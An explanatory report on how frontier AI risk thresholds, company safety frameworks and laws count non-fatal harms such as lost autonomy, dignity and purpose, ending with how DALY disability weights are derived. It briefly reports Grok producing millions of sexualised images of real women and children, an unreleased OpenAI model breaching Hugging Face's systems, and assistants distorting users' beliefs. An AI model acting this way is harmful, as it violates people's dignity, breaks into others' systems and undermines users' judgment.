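# Measuring non-fatal catastrophic harms in frontier AI risk thresholds

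## What does a frontier AI threshold measure, and what is a non-fatal catastrophe?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them publish a safety framework, which commits the company to test new models for dangerous abilities and act on the results. The frameworks rely on thresholds, which are points chosen in advance at which the company must add safeguards or hold a model back. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, the leading developers promised to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable.

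Most frontier AI risk thresholds are based on harms that people already know how to count, mainly deaths, injuries and financial damage. AI could also hurt very large numbers of people without killing, injuring or impoverishing them. A population might come to rely on AI for its opinions, or people in a whole occupation might lose the work that made them feel useful. A non-fatal catastrophic harm is a very large loss to many people other than their deaths. Whether we can compare such losses with deaths depends first on what thresholds measure.

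### Compute, capability and risk

In law and engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people has the same expected death toll as a certain accident that kills ten, though the first accident is a thousand times more severe. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave 166 experts this definition of risk, along with definitions of several kinds of threshold that differ in how directly they measure it.

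A training compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the frontier at the time at about 10^25 operations. Outsiders can check this number fairly easily, but it is a poor guide to harm because better data and more efficient algorithms produce the same ability with less computation. The experts in the survey widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

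A capability threshold describes something a model can do. OpenAI's framework places a model in its "High" category for cybersecurity if, for instance, the model can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well defended target. This doesn't require an estimate of how many attacks would follow. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also refers to harm, requiring enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without yet meeting Google DeepMind's, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the Google DeepMind wording for leaving "severe harm" undefined, which makes the capability threshold an implicit risk tolerance. Outsiders therefore cannot see how much risk the company has decided to accept.

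A risk threshold makes that figure explicit as a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. It might require that releasing a model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a given number of percentage points. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit limits of this sort. AI developers typically do not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as using capabilities as a proxy for risk.

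The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, describes two thresholds: one for abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards, and a later one for deciding whether training or deployment is acceptable. Even at the later threshold, a company needs some idea of the harm it is trying to prevent.

### From a capability to a harm

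A risk model is an attempt to put numbers on the chain of events between a capability and a harm. Anterola and colleagues work through the chain for cyberattacks. Their evidence of capability comes from tests such as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in which evaluators record how far an AI agent gets. The modeller then estimates three quantities for each route of attack: the number of attempts in a year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). The harm that AI adds is the difference between two products:

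added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, that one in a hundred succeeds, and that each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected harm rises to $400 million a year, so the model adds $300 million.

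An attack succeeds only if every phase works, so its success probability is the product of the probabilities for each phase. With three phases at 50% each, an attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time. Raising each phase to 60% increases the total to 21.6%, so a modest improvement at each phase can add a good deal of harm. The calculation depends on weak inputs. Anterola and colleagues present their cyber parameters as illustrative guesses, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to support any number.

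Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) want developers to set capability thresholds by first deciding how much risk is too much, then working out which capabilities would produce that much risk. Developers would then make their decisions mainly on capability tests. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled because they concern the harm itself, but that capabilities are easier to test, since nobody can yet estimate the probability of a rare AI catastrophe very reliably. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed had much the same worry about estimation, and also thought that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit.

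Koessler and her co-authors see another advantage in common units, which would let a company spend consistently on safety. Suppose that spending a million dollars on one danger averts two expected deaths, while spending it on another averts twenty. The company can see this gap and move the money only if it measures both dangers on the same scale. The same reasoning creates a problem for non-fatal harms, because the comparison won't direct any money to a loss that the scale leaves out, however large the loss is.

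The cyber model does not remove that difficulty, because Anterola and colleagues choose a unit of harm separately for each domain. However, h does not have to be a sum of money or a number of deaths for the arithmetic to work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a chain in which AI systems with general capabilities displace human labour and people lose autonomy as a result. A modeller could try to estimate the displacement, but the loss of autonomy is harder to estimate because it has no accepted h. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends systematic qualitative modelling for risks whose quantitative estimates have unacceptably large error bars. That would at least bring lost autonomy into a company's deliberations, but it would not settle how the loss compares with a given number of deaths.

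### Loss of autonomy, dignity and purpose

Loss of autonomy is a reduced ability to form one's own judgments and act on them, or to control one's own life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the land is scrub, or press them into ranking economic need above nature, against their own values. Or the person might see the forest clearly and value it, but submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that does not express what they think. A person can lose a skill without losing autonomy, as when a sailor forgets how to navigate by the stars and uses GPS.

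The same researchers also give an example involving many people. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, they found people who appeared to send AI-written romantic messages word for word, and others who asked the assistant for permission to make basic decisions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, but so many people now use such assistants that this is still a lot of conversations. The researchers measured only potential, since they could seldom observe what users went on to believe or do.

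People can also lose autonomy collectively. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as an outcome distinct from extinction. People survive, but their institutions no longer give them a practical way to shape important objectives, challenge decisions or change how AI is governed.

Company frameworks usually use "autonomy" to mean a model's ability to act without a human directing it. Microsoft's framework covers "advanced autonomy", and the developer Magic's covers "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* uses the word in the same sense, listing "Model Autonomy" among its eight risk categories. A model's autonomy does not determine whether it undermines human autonomy. A chatbot that only responds to prompts can still erode its user's judgment, while an agent that runs a warehouse overnight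 may leave everyone's judgment intact. A framework can therefore have an autonomy threshold without covering human autonomy.

Dignity is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dignity* finds no single incontestable meaning, and older senses such as social rank and composure remain in use alongside the modern one, an unearned worth or status that all humans share equally. If that worth is inherent, nobody can strictly lose it, so in a measure of harm, loss of dignity means being treated as, or made to feel, less than a person of equal standing.

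In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X started asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a statistical model and a broader count, and estimated just over three million sexualised images. Counting only deaths and financial losses would miss most of the harm.

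Loss of purpose means losing the activities, roles or aims that make a person's life seem worthwhile to them. There is reason to treat it separately from loss of autonomy, because a person could lose their purpose and keep their autonomy. Suppose AI displaces most of the world's translators within a few years and governments replace all their lost wages. The translators would be no poorer, and they may be as free as before to judge and choose, but the skill they built their lives around would be of little use to anyone. Some definitions still include loss of purpose under autonomy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, includes the loss of a fulfilling life trajectory under human agency and autonomy.

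This mass case is a projection, unlike the images on X. In its *Preliminary Report* for the United Nations, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) concludes that current research gives no clear picture of AI's effects on the labour market. It adds that new work is not automatically broad-based or high-quality, which could leave people early in their careers exposed.

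### Harm in itself and harm as a step towards deaths

If an AI system manipulated the public in two hostile states until their governments went to war, a conventional risk model would count the war dead. The manipulation would also deprive people of control over their own beliefs, but the model would include that loss only as a cause of the deaths, and would record no harm if no war followed. It would also record no harm if a population gradually and comfortably let AI systems make its judgments about politics, its neighbours and whom to marry, because nobody would die. Anyone who finds that result absurd is treating autonomy as something that matters in itself.

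Writers on AI risk often object to a harm both for its consequences and as a wrong in itself. The *Preliminary Report* defines "epistemic erosion" as the gradual loss of the collective ability to distinguish truth from falsehood, and warns that it helps to corrode the shared reality that democratic deliberation requires. The panel also lists autonomous opinion formation among the rights at stake when AI interferes in elections, and violating a right is wrong even if nobody dies. Both objections apply to job displacement too. In the scenario from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, people who lose their jobs can no longer afford to meet basic survival needs, which can lead to deaths. Income support would remove that danger but would not restore their lost sense of purpose.

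One way to separate non-fatal harms from fatal ones is to imagine that nobody dies and look at what harm remains. This helps avoid double counting. If a model already includes expected war deaths, the modeller should add only the loss of autonomy that people would suffer even without a war.

### The four quantities

To quantify what remains, a modeller needs to know how many people the loss affects, how large it is for each person, how long it lasts and what share of it AI caused. The simplest measure is the product of these four numbers. If ten million people lost 5% of their autonomy for two years, and AI caused half of the loss, the total would be 10,000,000 × 0.05 × 2 × 0.5, or 500,000 person-years of complete loss. These numbers are invented, and adding up small losses in this way is contentious. The result measures the severity of one outcome, but a risk threshold also requires the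 outcome's likelihood.

Even the number of people is harder to count than it seems. The estimates for Grok count images, and one woman may appear in hundreds of them. Similarly, the number of conversations with Claude is not the number of users.

Depth is the hardest of the four to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong effective influence), but offers it only as conceptual shorthand, and the score depends on which assessment someone chooses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI and lack methods for detecting the aggregate effects of many individual losses.

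Duration distinguishes temporary harm from permanent harm. Few studies have followed users for long, so it is often unclear whether a change in someone's decisions is a short adjustment to a new tool or will last. A permanent loss has no end date, so its total depends on how many future people the modeller decides to include.

Measuring how much of a harm AI caused requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. People believed falsehoods and lost their occupations long before chatbots, so those losses have to be subtracted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers already choose inconsistent baselines for the harms they do track. The comparison is even harder for losses of autonomy. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment rose in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they don't attribute the rise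 to any particular model, since the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. Some studies also suggest that people with existing mental health vulnerabilities turn to AI more heavily, in which case part of the loss came before they used a chatbot.

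## What do company frameworks and laws count as severe harm?

If researchers solved these measurement problems and showed that AI had deprived ten million people of much of their autonomy, whether a developer had to hold back a model would depend on how the company or the law defines severe harm. OpenAI's main definition and California's would not cover this loss, because they include only deaths, injuries and financial losses. Google, Anthropic and Meta use vaguer wording that might cover it, and European law refers directly to people's rights.

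### Definitions with and without numbers

OpenAI gives the clearest figures of these four companies. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas of capability that could lead to harm on this scale: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI doesn't define "grave injury", so severe mental illness might qualify. A loss of purpose without illness almost certainly would not, and the displaced translators in the earlier example would count only through any lost economic output.

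OpenAI is revising this document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described changes to monitoring, alignment and security, but not to the meaning of severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still used the existing thresholds and classed Astra as the company's first Critical model.

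Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, does not quantify harm in deaths or money. Google distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant" harm and ties each to a different kind of capability level. The April 2026 version added a glossary but still defines neither word.

Google has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google therefore has to judge whether severe harm would follow from the changed beliefs and behavior, but it does not say whether a mass loss of autonomy would itself be such a harm or whether only its consequences would count. It also has no lower level for manipulation that does significant but not severe damage, although it has one for chemical,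 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In 2023, Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no such figures. Its examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

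A non-fatal catastrophe could fit this wording. A population that could no longer tell good evidence from bad, or vote out a government, might well destabilize global systems. Loss of purpose fits less easily, because millions of people could find their lives less worthwhile without disrupting markets or governments. Anthropic's capability thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, which limits how much the definition matters. Anthropic comes closest to specifying a size in a footnote on novel weapons, which concerns events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Those consequences included lost schooling and long isolation as well as deaths, and Anthropic doesn't specify which it means.

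Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers outcomes with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". For cyberattacks, Meta narrows this to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, again without figures. One such outcome is mass fraud, including "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a false friendship or romance with someone before taking their savings. Meta counts the lost savings but doesn't count the victim's humiliation or the harm of discovering that a months-long relationship was fake.

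Meta takes a different approach to loss of control over AI. It treats two failures as catastrophic outcomes in their own right: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment or to monitor the model in operation. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow from either, without trying to list the possible disasters. This is a useful precedent because it shows that a company can set a threshold on a condition without estimating casualties. Someone could write a similar threshold for human autonomy, perhaps the point at which most users of an assistant no longer notice when it misleads them. They would still have to argue that this condition is bad enough to justify holding back a model, a step Meta can skip because it values control as protection against later disasters.

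### Persuasion and manipulation at OpenAI

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would rely on other tools, including investigations of influence operations and a ban on using its products to manipulate political views. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would handle these risks through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations after release.

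The argument about society has some force. A test before release can show how persuasive a model is in a conversation, but the damage to a country also depends on who uses the model, what else people read and whether anyone is arguing the other side, which a developer can't learn by examining the model. The argument from the definition is much weaker because it assumes its conclusion. If only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage count as severe, then changing the beliefs of a whole electorate is not severe until somebody is hurt or loses money. OpenAI gave no separate reason to think the harm would be small.

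In May 2026, OpenAI returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and the description includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes. However, the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks, according to its announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

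OpenAI publishes three capability tiers for each of cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for manipulation, the remaining systemic risk. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Even if it does, without a tier no test result can trigger extra safeguards before release.

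This document's definition of systemic risk is also looser than the Preparedness Framework's. It covers material risks of severe harm, "including" the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from one incident. The word "including" allows other kinds of harm, so OpenAI can list manipulation without showing that it would kill anybody.

### What the laws count

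The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's paraphrase is narrower because it mentions only fatalities. Under the Act, the incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

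These conditions exclude nearly all the losses described in the previous section. Even if a court treated Grok's nine days of sexualised images as a single incident, the women's loss of dignity would not be a serious injury in the ordinary sense or damage to property. A gradual decline in people's judgment would not be a single incident at all.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and adopted its threshold of 50 people. Neither version counts a loss of autonomy, dignity or purpose.

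The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly and sets no minimum number of victims. The definition covers a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also covers breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity, so an AI system that undresses people in photographs could plausibly cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. A lawyer would still have to identify which obligation had been broken, perhaps one in data protection law.

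The duty to report serious incidents applies after the event, however, and doesn't set how many infringements would make a model too dangerous to release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to setting such a threshold. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories with the most capable models agree to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and to define measurable risk tiers.

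European law therefore addresses non-fatal harm both before and after a model's release. Companies still largely decide how much of it is unacceptable, and as OpenAI's missing tiers show, a company can list manipulation as a risk without setting that limit.

### The case for a short list

Meta includes a risk in its framework only if it meets four criteria. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's list and has five. Both companies require a plausible causal path from the AI to the harm. The harm must also be severe (catastrophic, in Meta's version), either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost without AI. OpenAI also requires that evaluators be able to measure the relevant capability.

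The best reason for criteria like these is that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. A company that promised to hold back any model that "undermines human dignity" would have to argue about every release, and the people with the strongest commercial interest in the answer would probably win. Such criteria also help companies focus on the worst risks, which matters because a safety team that has to prepare for engineered pandemics has limited time for anything else. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most.

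Slow harms also leave time to respond. Google applies this reasoning to manipulation when deciding how heavily to guard a model against theft. It expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society can build defences, so it advises against security measures that would greatly slow innovation.

Companies can leave harms out of these frameworks and still consider them important. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, calls them serious, and leaves them to its other safety processes. Anthropic likewise points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

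But the criteria exclude less than they appear to. OpenAI's last criterion covers harms that are immediate *or* irremediable, so a slow loss could meet it if nobody could reverse the damage. A generation that grew up without forming its own opinions might be very hard to help, even if the damage took twenty years. The loss could also count as net new, because no earlier technology could hold a separate persuasive conversation with each of a billion people. It would still be hard to measure, and severity is an obstacle only because OpenAI defines it in deaths, injuries and dollars.

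The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, "Research Categories", for dangers that don't yet meet the framework's criteria. The list includes nuclear weapons, partly because OpenAI can't fully study them without access to classified information. OpenAI can therefore list a danger that it can't properly measure. Persuasion is not on the list, although OpenAI continues to study it outside the framework.

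*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* covers a much wider range of harms. Its eight categories include persuasion, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The paper, by Deepika Raman and colleagues, also notes that measuring quality of life instead of lives lost could change how much risk people are willing to accept.

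A made-up case shows how large the change could be. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing 1,000 deaths, and also takes away the equivalent of one good day a year from each of its ten million users. The expected death toll is 0.1 a year, or about four years of life if each victim would have lived another forty. The users together lose about 27,000 years. A company that counts only deaths would consider the model fairly safe, even though almost all the harm to quality of life comes from daily use. It would also never have to consider whether ten million lost days really add up like this.

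On balance, the arguments for a short list are good reasons not to make a release depend on a harm that nobody can yet test for, but they don't justify leaving that harm out of the research that might produce a test.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A risk threshold needs both a definition of severe harm and a limit on the acceptable probability of that harm. OpenAI's figures define only severity, so a company could apply them while accepting a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of such an outcome or while refusing a one-in-a-million chance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the companies lacked a quantitative risk tolerance.

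The companies' 2026 revisions still describe acceptable risk in words that two careful readers could apply differently to the same model. Google will release a model that has reached one of its levels if safeguards bring the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". Anthropic wants developers to make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Meta requires safeguards that reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model, meaning one that could not substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome.

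The acceptable level of risk can also depend on what competitors have released. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google also considers what other public models can do when it assesses the risk its own model would add.

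Companies may not need to specify how much loss of autonomy is tolerable before they include this non-fatal harm in their thresholds. They already have thresholds for biological weapons without having published a tolerable probability of a pandemic. But they have a much better idea of which abilities would help a person make a weapon than of which would cause a loss of autonomy. A threshold for autonomy would need the most work on identifying the relevant abilities.

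### Dollars per person

Several definitions include both a number of people harmed and a sum of money. Dividing the sum by the number of people gives an implied dollar amount per person, which for SB 53 is $20 million ($1 billion divided by 50).

OpenAI's wording is less exact. If "thousands" starts at 1,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at $100 billion, the implied value is $100 million per person. However, the same words could mean anything from 2,000 to nearly 10,000 people and from $200 billion to nearly $1 trillion. Pairing opposite ends of those ranges gives values from about $20 million to about $500 million per person, so $100 million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

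US government agencies have an official figure to compare these with, called the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay, or what extra wages they will accept, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses this figure, in 2024 dollars, to decide whether a safety measure such as a crash barrier is worth its cost.

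| Definition | Implied dollars per person | Multiple of $13.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | about $100 million | 7.3 |
| California's SB 53 | $20 million | 1.5 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | $10 million | 0.7 |
| Top severity level in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues | $100,000 | 0.007 |

The highest of these prices is a thousand times the lowest. A high price means that a definition's financial threshold is hard to meet compared with its threshold for harm to people. Relative to the official value, OpenAI requires a very large economic loss to match a thousand deaths. The survey's top level has the opposite bias, because its financial threshold is equivalent to far fewer deaths than its death threshold.

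These prices should not be read as considered judgments about the value of a life, because joining two amounts with "or" need not mean that they are equally bad. A school might close if 20 centimetres of snow falls or if the temperature drops below minus 20, but that doesn't mean a centimetre of snow is as bad as a degree of cold. New York's amendments support this reading. They doubled the implied price from $10 million to $20 million by changing the number of people, presumably because legislators wanted to match California, not because they had come to value lives twice as highly.

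SB 53 has no real exchange rate between deaths and property damage, so it can exclude an incident with a larger total loss than one it covers. An incident expected to cause 49 deaths and $900 million in property damage falls below both thresholds. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, those deaths are equivalent to $671 million, which brings the total to nearly $1.6 billion. An incident expected to cause 51 deaths and no property damage qualifies, although its total is only about $700 million. Because the definition doesn't combine different kinds of harm, it also provides no way to add a loss of autonomy to deaths or property damage.

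Injuries complicate the comparison further. OpenAI, California and New York count a badly injured person the same as a dead one, but the Department of Transportation values an injury as a fraction of a death, from 0.3% for a minor injury to 10.5% for a serious one and 59.3% for a critical one. It bases these fractions on estimates of how much each kind of injury reduces quality of life. On its figures, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million and 50 serious injuries to about $72 million, although either could satisfy the same clause of SB 53.

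## How does a disability-adjusted life year weigh illness against death?

Neither California's law nor OpenAI's framework has a way to add deaths to other kinds of harm. Since the 1990s, public health has had a unit for adding deaths to illness, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or poor health. It is the main unit of the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people around the world lose to each disease and injury. The latest edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), puts the total loss in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs.

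The DALY is an obvious model for comparing non-fatal catastrophes with deaths, because it already compares deaths with conditions as different as blindness and depression. Whether it could also cover a loss of autonomy or purpose depends on what its numbers mean and how researchers obtain them.

### Adding illness to death

The DALY is the sum of two quantities, years of life lost (YLL) and years lived with disability (YLD):

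DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL = deaths × years of life lost per death

YLD = cases × disability weight × duration in years

"Disability" here means any loss of health, even a brief one such as a week of flu. The disability weight is a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death).

Suppose that 10,000 people are ill for six months with a condition whose weight is 0.4. Together they lose 2,000 years of healthy life (10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5). Suppose also that an accident kills 40 people who would each have lived another 50 years. They too lose 2,000 years in total, so by this measure the illness and the accident are equally bad.

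The weight applies to each year of illness, so a person who is ill for six months at a weight of 0.4 loses 0.2 years. That is 0.4% of what each accident victim loses, not 40%. The US Department of Transportation's fractions instead compare a whole injury with a whole death.

The number of DALYs in a death also depends on the victim's age. If the 40 people had been old, with only ten years left each, the total would have been 400 lost years, and it would take 200 such deaths to match the illness. The Global Burden of Disease study uses one standard life expectancy table for the remaining years, so the death of a 30-year-old counts as the same number of lost years in Chad as in Japan, even though people in Japan live much longer. SB 53 and OpenAI's framework count each death as one, regardless of age.

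### New cases and existing cases

The YLD formula above starts from new cases and assigns all of their future illness to the year in which it begins. Since its 2010 edition, the Global Burden of Disease study has mainly used a variant based on prevalence, the number of people who have a condition at a given time:

YLD in a year = people living with the condition × disability weight

Suppose 1,000 people go blind at 40 and live for another 40 years. The weight for blindness is 0.187. Counting new cases gives 7,480 healthy years lost in the year they go blind and none afterwards. Counting existing cases gives 187 in each of the 40 years, which adds up to the same total.

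The prevalence method suits a health ministry that wants to know how much illness its population has now. A risk threshold concerns the harm a future event would cause, so the method based on new cases fits better. The prevalence method would count a permanent loss of autonomy and one that will end in a year equally in their first year. The method based on new cases also closely resembles the earlier calculation for lost autonomy, with the disability weight in place of depth.

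### Person trade-offs

Researchers can estimate deaths, cases and durations from hospital records and surveys, but a disability weight requires a judgment about how bad a condition is. A small group of health professionals made these judgments for the first comprehensive set of weights, which the Global Burden of Disease study published in 1996. The group weighted 483 consequences of 131 diseases and injuries, partly through a method called the person trade-off.

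In a person trade-off, a respondent chooses between two health programmes. One programme might give an extra year of life to 1,000 healthy people, while the other gives a year free of some condition to a larger group. The interviewer changes the size of the second group until the respondent finds the programmes equally good. If that happens at 2,500 people, the condition's weight is 1,000 ÷ 2,500, or 0.4.

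The 1996 panel also considered a second version, in which one programme extended the lives of healthy people and the other extended the lives of people with the condition. A respondent who gives the condition a weight of 0.4 should think that extending 1,000 healthy lives is as good as extending about 1,667 lives with the condition, because each year with the condition is worth 0.6 of a healthy year. Many people found this version offensive because it requires respondents to value saving a disabled person less than saving a healthy one.

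Person trade-off questions have the advantage of comparing illness with death directly. But they are hard to answer, and the answers mix judgments about how bad a condition is with judgments about who should get help.

### Which of two people is healthier?

In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) asked members of the public, instead of professionals, a much easier question. In this method, called paired comparison, respondents read or heard short descriptions of two imaginary people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. The descriptions used everyday language and focused on symptoms and on what the person could no longer do.

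The researchers surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, mostly in their homes, with telephone interviews in the United States. Each person answered 15 comparisons. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries took part online. These web respondents were far from typical, since 93% had higher education and 44% lived in the United States. Together, the surveys covered 220 health states, such as mild anaemia or a severe episode of depression.

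Nobody had to say *how much* healthier one person was than the other. The researchers inferred this from how often respondents disagreed, using a statistical method called probit regression. The idea is that people usually agree when one condition is much worse than another, and are more divided when the two are close. The model gives each condition a position on a line, and the distance between two positions determines the predicted split in the answers:

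probability that A is judged healthier than B = Φ(position of A − position of B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance into a probability. At a distance of zero, people split evenly, and at a distance of one, about 84% choose the healthier person. If 84% of people choose A over B, and 84% choose B over C, then A and C are two units apart, and the model predicts that about 98% will choose A over C.

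This approach assumes that the more people disagree about which of two conditions is worse, the closer the conditions are in severity. If everyone agreed that losing two toes was slightly worse than losing one, this comparison on its own would make the two conditions look very far apart. Comparisons with other conditions help to correct such errors, because the model's positions must fit nearly 380,000 answers at once.

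The answers were similar across countries. When Salomon and colleagues ran the model separately for each survey, the results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the combined results everywhere except Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Tanzania's respondents had the least education on average, yet their results correlated at 0.89 with those of the highly educated web sample.

A second study, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015), added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden and increased the number of health states to 235. Some respondents saw the same pair of conditions at the start and end of the survey, and 71% of them gave the same answer both times. The results differed little between people told that the conditions would last for life and people told that they would last a week, which supports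 the DALY's assumption that severity and duration are separate quantities.

Small changes in the descriptions mattered more. In the first study, complete hearing loss had a weight of only 0.033. The weight rose to 0.215 after the researchers added that the person had difficulty communicating and relating to other people, which the original description had left people to imagine. A description of lost autonomy would probably raise the same problem, because someone would have to decide how much of the effect on a person's life to spell out.

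### Where death lies on the scale

The paired comparisons rank illnesses and estimate the gaps between them, but they cannot show how any illness compares with death, because both imaginary people are alive. To fix the ends of the scale, Salomon and colleagues asked some of the web respondents to compare health programmes. *Appendix 1. GBD data collection, modeling/analysis, and dissemination*, which describes the methods of the 2021 edition, gives an example. One programme prevents 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. The other prevents 2,000 people from getting a non-fatal illness that causes lifelong health problems. The respondent chooses the programme they think has the greater overall health benefit.

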